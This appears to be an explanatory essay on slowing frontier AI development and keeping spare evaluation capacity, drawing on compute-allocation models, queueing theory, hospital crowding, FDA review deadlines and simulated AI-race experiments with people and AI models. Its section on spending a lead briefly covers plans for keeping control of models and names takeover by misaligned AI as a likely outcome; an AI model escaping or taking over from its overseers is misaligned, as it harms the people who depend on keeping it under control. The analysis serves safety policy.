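A developer that wants more compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options by how much hazard each removes for the same loss of customer services. Only taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each one arrives. That option therefore removes 25% more hazard per unit of compute, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when capability research finishes.

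The comparison depends on how many of those chips can serve customers. If all of them can, the customers' share jumps from 45% to 95% at the end of the period, so delaying the end loses a lot of service. Taking compute from customers then removes 0.084 of cumulative hazard per unit of lost service, while taking it from capability research removes 0.062. If none of the chips can serve customers, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, and taking compute from research loses less service for the same reduction in hazard. The two sources are equal when customers end up with 63.5% of compute.

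Each percentage point cut from capability research causes less delay if the developer already spends heavily on it. Gan finds that when the research share is above 64%, the cut should come from capability research even if customers can use every chip this frees. According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier developer devoted at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers.

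In Gan's main case, customers give up 11.5% of their services during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. This is enough to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8% for the whole period. Spending more of the same budget early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

Using compute for safety early gives more protection because knowledge gained in month 2 reduces hazard for 16 months, compared with two months for knowledge gained in month 16. Early compute is also worth less to customers because the models available to them are still weak. However, Gan's model favours early safety work by assuming that learning depends on the share of compute used for safety rather than the amount. A developer therefore learns as much from 5% at the start as from 5% at the end, when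 it has eight times as many chips. If safety experiments need large amounts of compute, developers would learn less in the early months than the model implies.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for a government to slow frontier development. The government would start with a stopgap pause, then either set minimum compute shares or limit which models may do AI research, and finally cap assessed risk. Gan estimates the effect of similar rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, retuning each rule for each set.

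| Option | AI Futures Project's example | Change in risk across Gan's ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on capability gains | All compute serves customers | 21 to 68 points lower, if the freed compute goes to safety research instead |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Only older models for AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | From 12 points higher to 36 lower |
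| Cap on assessed risk | Under 1% a month for each company | From 24 points higher to 74 lower |

A minimum share of compute for safety research is hard to enforce because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. If a company used its safety compute to build stronger models, its competitors could then read that research.

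The AI Futures Project considers the cap on risk the best option if a government can run it well. A company could meet the cap by slowing down, withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design. But assessors would have to judge risks that nobody knows how to measure, under pressure from the companies. The length of the delay is also unpredictable, because it depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. In Gan's calculations, a fixed cap causes 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes compute shares causes the same delay in both cases. A country with a rival a year behind could not keep to a cap that caused such long delays.

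The two sources also differ on when to slow down. The AI Futures Project objects that fixed compute shares add most of their time at low capability levels. It would prefer the extra time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of early safety knowledge also becomes useless for the final models, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the pause cuts the risk by 47.9 points instead of 44.8.

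On these figures, pausing early is a small mistake that loses at most three points. But a threefold gain may be far too small if AI systems end up doing nearly all the safety research, and the AI Futures Project's case for late delay assumes they will.

### Spending a lead

A developer uses up its lead when it slows or stops capability work to focus on safety while rivals catch up. If it is six months ahead and stops for four, it has about two months left. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American methods and training on the outputs of American models.

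Greenblatt's (2025) *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* sorts strategies by how much time political will could make available. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled advance. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the only time available is the leading company's lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, the company as a whole does not slow down, and a small internal team does what it can with limited compute.

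*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describes how a company might use its lead under Plan C. The company keeps advancing until its models can automate both AI research and safety research, then pauses. It uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy enough to manage further development. It keeps some in reserve because the models will then have to build safe successors while competitors are still racing.

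The company might pause earlier if it could no longer control its models, or if its lead were unusually large. It might also do so if its security were poor. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's work, they slow down when the leader does, so the pause uses up little of the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much leads of this length could reduce the risk of catastrophe. The probabilities of catastrophe below assume that the developer pauses at the start of the 18 months and moves its compute for capability research to safety. It then follows its original path, which would have carried a 75% risk without the pause.

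| Length of pause | Productivity as Gan assumes | Half as productive | One tenth as productive | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 62% | 69% | 74% | 75% |
| 9 months | 24% | 46% | 70% | 76% |
| 12 months | 15% | 38% | 68% | 76% |

If safety research is as productive as assumed, a company with a nine-month lead can remove most of the risk. If it is a tenth as productive, a nine-month lead reduces the risk by four percentage points more than a two-month lead does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that current models help safety researchers get much more done than they did a few years ago. Gan points out that this is a reason for optimism but not an estimate of their productivity.

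### Waiting before an irreversible step

Gan's equation treats the danger of each model as known, so waiting helps only by making models safer. But waiting can also reveal whether a model is dangerous, which is useful even if nobody learns how to make it safer. Suppose a release is worth 10 if the model is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20%. Releasing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If another month of testing would show for certain whether the model is harmful, but reduce the value of a safe release to 9, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, because the developer can cancel a harmful release. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value".

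How fast to proceed then depends on whether people learn about a technology's risks by waiting or by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the risks as time passes, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Joshua Gans (2025), a different economist from Gan, finds that learning from adoption generally favours moving faster. Both kinds of learning apply to AI, because researchers can study an existing model for longer, but some faults appear only when many people use it.

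*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how strong its bias is.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date that changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the firm itself with only its own information, and forbids the firm to exceed it. A firm with no extra information cannot do worse for society than that path. A better-informed firm may stay below the cap to keep the option of halting. When even a firm that likes to gamble prefers to hold back, society gains from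 its restraint too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace. The proof covers one firm and a regulator that can fully enforce the cap, so it does not show what a country should do if its rivals ignore the cap.

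The assumption that nobody can scale back down fits some AI releases better than others. In the example above, suppose the developer hosts the model itself and can withdraw it quickly enough to limit the harm to 3. Releasing now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3, or 7.4, slightly more than the 7.2 from waiting. If the developer publishes the weights, the possible loss is still 30, and the extra month of testing is well worth it.

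## Spare capacity in queues, hospitals and drug review

An extra month of testing is useful only if someone is free to do it. A developer may have room in its schedule while its evaluators are still busy with the previous model. Hospitals and drug regulators have struggled with the same problem for much longer than AI companies, and they keep records of what went wrong afterwards.

### Why busy teams fall behind

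Consider an evaluation team that tests one model at a time. Models arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer to test than others, so a model sometimes has to wait while the team finishes an earlier one. The team can catch up only in its quiet weeks. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait:

waiting time ≈ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [(ca² + cs²)/2] · τ

Here τ is the average time needed to test one model, and ρ is utilization, the share of the team's time spent testing. The second bracket measures variation: ca is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and cs is the same ratio for the length of the tests. If models arrived at equal intervals and every test took equally long, both ratios would be 0 and no model would wait.

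Suppose a test takes three weeks on average, and ca and cs are both 1, so that gaps and tests vary by about as much as their own averages. The variation term is then 1, and everything depends on how busy the team is:

| Utilization | A new model arrives every | Average wait | Average wait if the variation term doubles | Time to recover from three weeks of unplanned work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 9 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
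| 80% | 3.75 weeks | 12 weeks | 24 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 95% | 3.2 weeks | 57 weeks | 114 weeks | 60 weeks |

A team that goes from 80% to 95% utilization tests 19% more models, but the average wait grows almost fivefold. The last column shows why such a team cannot absorb an unexpected delay. If one model takes three weeks longer than planned, the team has to make up those weeks in its spare time. At 60% utilization, it has two spare days in each five-day week and catches up in under two months. At 95%, it has a quarter of a day, and another delay will probably occur before it has caught up from the first.

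Surprises also increase the variation term, because a model with unexpected abilities needs tests that nobody planned. Doubling that term doubles the wait, even if the average workload stays the same. A developer can lower the variation term by spacing its models evenly. At 80% utilization, halving the term cuts the wait from 12 weeks to 6, the same reduction as testing a sixth fewer models.

Sharing a queue also shortens the wait, because one team no longer sits idle while the other has a backlog. Two teams that each work at 80% of capacity and have separate queues with an average wait of 12 weeks could cut that wait to 5.3 weeks, with no extra staff, by taking models from one common queue. This assumes that the gaps between arrivals and the test lengths both follow the exponential distribution (a standard case in which ca and cs equal 1).

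All this assumes that a model can wait. If the developer has already announced a launch date, it won't let the model wait 57 weeks, and the team will shorten its tests. Suppose the team at 95% utilization cuts every test by a fifth, from 3 weeks to 2.4. Its utilization falls to 76%, which on paper leaves about a quarter of its time free, and the average wait falls to 7.6 weeks. The developer has cut its testing time by 20% and its queue by 87%, which will look like an excellent trade to anyone who can see the queue but not the faults that the longer tests would have uncovered.

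Kingman's formula gives the long-run average wait for a single team that takes models in order of arrival. It is most accurate for very busy teams, but an average wait of 57 weeks would take many years to build up, and a frontier developer would have hired people or changed its methods long before that. The figures illustrate how steeply waits rise with utilization. They are not forecasts, and they don't measure how busy real evaluators are.

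### Full hospital wards

A hospital cannot turn emergency patients away, so a crowded ward is in much the same position as an evaluation team with a fixed launch date. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) looked for the occupancy level at which crowding starts to increase deaths. They used 2004 and 2005 records of 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a heart attack, a stroke or pneumonia. For each of a patient's first seven full days in hospital, the researchers examined how the chance of dying varied with the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far.

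Kuntz and colleagues found no significant effect on deaths up to a hospital occupancy of 92.5%, but above that level deaths rose steeply. The 95% confidence interval for this tipping point runs from 88.9% to 96.0%. They estimate that crowding above the tipping point caused 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the sample, or one in 55. Most patients never experienced such crowding, but among the 14,321 who did, it accounted for one death in seven.

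They attribute this to the way a hospital uses up its buffers as it fills. The first buffer is empty beds, since hospitals usually plan for an average occupancy of 85% to 90%. Managers can then ask for overtime, hire temporary nurses or cancel planned operations. Doctors and nurses work harder and give the sickest patients priority. Once these buffers run out, staff begin to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress makes them more prone to error. Quality of care has then become the last buffer, although no manager decided to use it as one. An evaluation team that shortens its tests to meet a launch date is also using the quality of its work as a buffer.

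Hospitals may send healthier patients home early when wards are full, leaving sicker patients who are more likely to die regardless of crowding. To account for this, Kuntz and colleagues' main model keeps discharged patients in the calculation as if they had survived the week. A second model estimates the doctors' discharge decisions directly and puts the tipping point at 92.4%. The study is observational, so other unmeasured differences between crowded and quiet weeks could explain part of the effect, though it compares each department with itself and adjusts for the season and the day of the week.

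The tipping point also affects what kind of reserve is worth buying. Adding 1% to the capacity of every department would have prevented 21 of the 78 deaths, at a cost of €30.4 million a year, or about €1.4 million per life saved. Kuntz and colleagues calculate that adding the same beds but bringing in the extra doctors and nurses only on days above the tipping point would have prevented as many deaths for 43% less money. This assumes suitable staff are available at short notice, which is a strong assumption when neighbouring hospitals are full too. Sharing capacity between nearby hospitals would have prevented 34% of the deaths from crowding.

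Small units seem to need proportionally more spare capacity. Niggli, in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, describes a later University of Basel study in which smaller Swiss hospitals reached their capacity limit much earlier than larger ones. Queueing theory would predict this, because a few extra patients take up a larger share of a small ward's beds. Teams that evaluate frontier models are also small, so they may need proportionally more spare capacity too.

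### Approvals just before a deadline

Drug review resembles AI evaluation more closely than hospital care does, because reviewers decide whether to let a new product onto the market. In 1992 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) money from industry fees in return for review deadlines. The FDA had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing the fees. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later shortened to 10, for standard drugs.

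Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. After review deadlines were introduced in 1992, approvals clustered just before them, a pattern that had not existed earlier. A priority drug in its sixth month of review was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth.

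Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs from the deadline era to see which developed safety problems. For drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a serious new warning on the label were 3.3 times those for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, they suggest that the deadlines left less time for the last stage of review, when officials decide how to manage risks and warn doctors about them. An AI developer that runs late and drops the week it had set aside for repairs likewise loses time to deal with risks.

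FDA economists dispute the result. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) reports clear errors in the data and says the analysis leaves out obvious alternative explanations. With a corrected dataset and more control variables, it finds no robust or statistically significant link. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) then used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and again found no association between review timing and later warnings or withdrawals. Only 11 of those drugs were withdrawn, though. With so few cases, a study can easily miss a real effect, and a handful of coding errors can produce a false one, so the sevenfold figure in particular deserves little weight.

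Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) got a result closer to Carpenter's. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, they followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.1. They counted official safety communications as well as withdrawals and new warnings, which gave them 123 events. This may be why they found a link and Schick and colleagues did not.

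Much of the dispute is about whether haste makes a drug riskier or riskier drugs take until the deadline to review. Downing and colleagues also found that drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety problems. They suggested that some applications pass quickly because they contain clearer evidence of safety, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*. If easy cases finish early, the cases left at the deadline will be mostly hard ones, even if nobody rushes. Similarly, a short testing window for an AI model can mean that the developer cut its tests or that the model was a minor update with little to find.

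Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly get round this problem by studying dates unrelated to the drug. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issue 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also bunch at the end of each month and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in Asia. None of these dates is a formal deadline, but Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before them. Regulators approve especially many drugs in December if they have approved few earlier in the year.

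Drugs approved in these rushes later have more reported side effects, including more deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were chemically or functionally more novel, or that companies timed their applications to arrive then. Their evidence that regulators hurry is strong, but their evidence of harm is weaker because people report more side effects from popular drugs. The researchers also ran checks that account for how widely Americans used each drug. Their rough estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year is very uncertain.

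Patients might gain from hurried reviews even if these let through more dangerous drugs. Cohen and colleagues point out that a regulator may be too cautious the rest of the time, and that their study cannot measure the benefits of earlier treatment. But there would be no reason to relax the standard only in December. They propose spreading approvals more evenly, or putting some drugs from busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. The holding tank is a form of slack used only after a rush.

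Together, these studies make it likely that deadlines do some damage to drug review, but they don't establish how much. They provide little evidence against speed itself, since the quickest reviews had the best record.

### Earnings targets and a launch schedule

Companies set themselves deadlines too. Investors punish a firm that misses financial analysts' profit forecast, even slightly, so a firm that only just meets the forecast has often strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at such firms with injuries at firms that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. From 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met or beat the forecast, against one in 27 at the other firms, a raw difference of roughly 12%, according to the trade publication OHS Insider. After adjusting for other factors, Caskey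 and Ozel estimated the difference at 5% to 15%.

Injuries were higher where workloads had risen and where firms had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more, and in firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers under pressure seem to protect safety better when neglecting it has consequences they can see.

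Outside attention is not harmful in itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight is weak, and that their managers talk about safety more often in calls with investors. Analysts may restrain a firm by watching it and still push it to cut corners in a quarter when it can barely meet the forecast.

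Statistics like these can't show how a target changes a particular decision. In its 2003 report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed one such decision in detail. NASA had committed to finishing the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date.

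In October 2002 insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Atlantis, and struck a booster rocket. NASA's managers ordered an analysis but did not classify the strike as an anomaly that they had to resolve before flying again. The due date for the analysis then slipped until after Columbia's flight. In January 2003 foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The Board listed schedule pressure among the organizational causes, along with years of tight budgets and a habit of treating foam strikes as routine.

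One accident cannot show how often a tight schedule leads to disaster, and investigators who know the outcome will find warnings more obvious than they were at the time. The case is still instructive because NASA had a warning three months early and people who could study it, but its schedule did not allow the next launch to wait for the answer.

### Too much slack

Kingman's formula suggests a limit to how much spare capacity a developer should want, because each addition shortens the average wait by less than the one before. In the example, reducing utilization from 95% to 85% cuts the average wait by 40 weeks. Reducing it from 60% to 50% saves only a week and a half, though the team gives up just as much work.

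Organizations can also waste slack. Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati, in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), surveyed 264 departments in the subsidiaries of two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if 10% of their staff's time or budget were suddenly diverted. Departments with a moderate amount of slack were the most innovative. Those with very little lacked the time or money to experiment, while those with a lot kept weak projects going because nobody had to justify them.

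This evidence concerns innovation, not safety, and comes from managers' own reports at one point in time. The best amount of slack for innovation may well differ from the best amount for catching faults. But the loss of discipline could affect safety teams too. An evaluation group with unlimited time might keep running tests without saying what result would stop a launch. Nohria and Gulati's question is also a good one to ask an AI developer: if a tenth of the evaluators had to drop their work tomorrow, which tests would not happen?

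A different objection is that people who feel safer take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that compulsory safety features in American cars had not reduced total road deaths, because drivers drove more dangerously and harmed more pedestrians. In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers riding in them noted that drivers cornered more sharply and kept less carefully to their lanes.

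Full compensation seems to be the exception. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) studied laws across the American states and found that seat belts reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. One plausible reason for the difference is that drivers notice better brakes at every corner and can use them to save time, whereas a seat belt does nothing until a crash.

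If that is right, AI developers are closer to the taxi drivers, because they know what safeguards they have and earn money by releasing sooner. Laboratories in Gan's model of a race behave the same way, speeding up when safety research improves. A developer that can withdraw an AI model within minutes may test it less before release. It would then be relying on the ability to withdraw the model, which would no longer be spare capacity.

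### How much carries over to AI

German hospitals see the same illnesses every year, so last winter is a fair guide to how much capacity a ward will need next winter. Past tests are a weaker guide for frontier developers, who test only a few models a year, each with capabilities its predecessors lacked. Suppose an evaluation team plans for three weeks per model and 80% utilization. If the next generation takes 25% longer, or 3.75 weeks on average, utilization reaches 100% and the queue grows without limit, even without unusually long tests. A developer therefore needs spare capacity for growth in average testing time as well as for variation around that average.

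An AI model also changes while evaluators are testing it, so a slow test may cover only an earlier snapshot, as some of Anthropic's did for Mythos Preview. A drug remains the same molecule throughout its review, so a late finding still applies to what patients take. Waiting in a queue therefore does more harm in AI testing than Kingman's formula implies, because some of the completed work goes out of date.

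Correlated demand is the bigger difficulty. Hospitals gain from sharing capacity because they rarely all fill up on the same day. If two equally large evaluation groups pool their staff and their busy periods are unrelated, demand relative to size fluctuates 29% less for the pool than for each group alone. If the correlation between their workloads is 0.8, it fluctuates only 5% less. Developers that time their releases to answer a rival's would produce this kind of correlation, and an outside evaluator serving several of them would get all its requests in the same few weeks.

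Faults can be correlated as well. A crowded ward in Cologne doesn't endanger patients in Munich, but every copy of a frontier model has the same weights and so the same weaknesses. A newly discovered way around the safeguards can affect all customers at once, and a response team large enough for an average week's incidents would be far too small. Adding evaluators doesn't help much if they all use the same tests. If two independent tests each miss 20% of serious faults, together they will miss 4%, but if both tests miss the same faults, they will still miss 20%.

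For these reasons, the numbers from other industries should not become targets for AI. The 92.5% figure from German hospitals measures bed occupancy relative to each department's fullest night in the study period, and it is based on thousands of recorded deaths. Nobody has a comparable record for evaluation teams. The steep rise in delay near full utilization applies more readily to AI, because it results from variation in the work rather than anything specific to medicine.

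Another finding is that staff under pressure quietly lower the quality of their work to keep up. A developer could check for this by recording, before each test starts, how long it should take, and then comparing that with the time evaluators actually spent. When launch dates are fixed, the gap between the two is a better sign of overload than the length of the queue.

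## Experiments with people in simulated races

Researchers have asked people to play AI developers to see how they trade safety for speed when a rival might get there first. Doctors on a full ward and drug reviewers near a deadline are also short of time, but they have no rival to beat. There has been one controlled experiment with simulated races, a repeat of it with AI models as the players, and several series of role-play exercises.

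### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and told them that they represented rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more in every round, whatever the rival did:

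| Points for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

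The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs, and players could see their own current risk on screen.

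A lead in this game works like a reserve, although players don't formally hold one. If a player who is one step ahead plays Safe while the rival plays Unsafe, the rival takes two rounds to draw level.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards by 338 players in 172 pairs.

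### What predicted an Unsafe choice

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a person's attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Yet over an average race of nine rounds at 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, compared with 6.8 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

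Fernández Domingos and Han measured attitudes to risk by having each person pick one of six bets, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked the riskier bets were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% level after seeing the first results. Players at that level chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, about eight percentage points more than at the higher levels. Risk may not explain the difference, because the 10% sessions took place months later and with different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players at the 10% level and only 23% at 60%. In a regression that adjusts for nationality and other personal traits, the difference is not statistically significant.

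Since neither prediction held, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how each race had unfolded. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe). If a player chose Safe in the last round, the odds that they now choose Unsafe are 1.8 times as high when the rival played Unsafe in that round as when the rival played Safe. If both played Safe, each step that the player is behind multiplies the odds by about 1.3. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the rival's Unsafe move raises the chance to 65%, and being one step behind raises it to 57%.

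The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is fragile, although the paper's title emphasises it. The effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and appears only after the player's own Safe moves. After an Unsafe move, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, position made no clear difference. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of the rival's behaviour, because a player can fall behind only if the rival has played Unsafe more often. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the two.

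The effect of the rival's last move is more robust, but it also depends on the method. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout. In that analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of an Unsafe response by 1.3 instead of 1.8, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the same data with a different statistical model. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in the model's predictions, race position 14% and the maximum risk 12%. But the model's balanced accuracy was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of what people did remains unexplained. Still, the data suggest that players paid more attention to each other than to the size of the risk.

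### What happens to a reserve when a rival moves

Suppose a developer has set aside three extra weeks for testing, and its rival launches a stronger model. The launch doesn't change the developer's own model or what three more weeks of tests would find. But if developers behave like the players in this experiment, the developer is more likely to give up some of those weeks. A developer that is still ahead might do the same after seeing its rival skip tests. Plans for slack usually base the number of weeks on the size of the risk. These results are a reason to also ask who could decide to give up those weeks, and what they would do if a rival launched first.

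The rules of the game probably exaggerate the effect of being behind, because only winners can suffer a setback. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe round adds 10 percentage points to the winner's risk of a setback. A player who is safely ahead has about 110 points at stake, so playing one more Unsafe round loses them about 11 points on average and gains them 1.4. A player too far behind to catch up gains the same 1.4 points and risks nothing. Some behavior that looks like fear of falling behind may therefore be sensible play. A real developer in second place still faces the risk, because its model can cause a disaster whether or not it wins.

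A setback in the game also hurts only the player who took the risk. If a disaster would hit everyone, as in Gan's model of racing labs, a cautious player protects its rival as well as itself and remains exposed to the rival's recklessness, which weakens the selfish case for caution. But people who will gamble with their own £2 might hesitate to gamble with other people's lives, and an experiment with stakes this small cannot show which effect is stronger.

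Each player also decided alone and within two minutes, with no board, no regulator and no way to talk to the rival. Players could see the size of the risk on the screen, whereas a developer facing a surprise capability gain doesn't know how large the risk is, and one of the main uses of slack is to find out. Nobody has yet run a version of this race in which players can take extra time to learn how dangerous their technology is.

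### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same two-player game, with ten races for each model at each level of risk. They report how often several of the models chose Unsafe. The first column of results gives the prediction of an evolutionary model of the game, similar to Han's earlier one.

| Maximum risk | Evolutionary prediction | People | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
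|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 100% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 72.3% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% | 14.5% | 56.7% | 53.9% |

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, which was closer to the prediction than people came in either case. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same averages as people, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of human choices, was only a weak predictor of the model's choices.

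In a further 180 races with three to five players, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that trailing players take more risks. But when Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). They suggest that these leaders were ahead because they had often chosen Unsafe, which moves a player faster. The same effect could explain why people who were ahead after an Unsafe move tended to choose Unsafe again. Among the human players, winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

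Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play. GPT-5 nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Most of the formal models predict more danger with more competitors, but these results are a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

These agents may be poor stand-ins for company managers. Changing the executive's description from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. The agents may also misunderstand the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better, but a well-formed answer doesn't prove that a model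 kept track of the race.

The same caution applies to larger simulations. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), some AI models play developers that divide their effort among research, safety and products, while others play funders and a regulator. This adds some of the institutions missing from the two-player game. But the prompts also describe one developer as a company with a safety mission and another as focused on building artificial general intelligence. If one sentence about an executive can make a cautious player reckless, these descriptions may determine much of the outcome.

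### Role-play with teams

Role-play exercises lack experimental control, but they let players negotiate, form alliances and change their minds over several hours. The best-known one about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game played with cards and dice. Its designers had run 30 events with an earlier version by the time they published *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019).

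In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. They conclude that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for limiting catastrophic risks, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align.

Facilitators' experience is weak evidence of how often teams gave up safety for speed. A facilitator would remember an open clash between two teams but might well forget a team that quietly spent an extra turn on testing. Facilitators can also influence play, and one who expects races to end badly may unintentionally push a game that way.

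The games cannot validate growing alarm about runaway competition, although Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that they do. People playing a game with a race built into it will mostly race, so the games are good for discovering how a reserve might disappear but poor for estimating how often it would. For example, a team that is behind might attack the leader's systems, which players in the online experiment could not do. The leader would then need its spare staff for defence just when it had planned to use them for testing.

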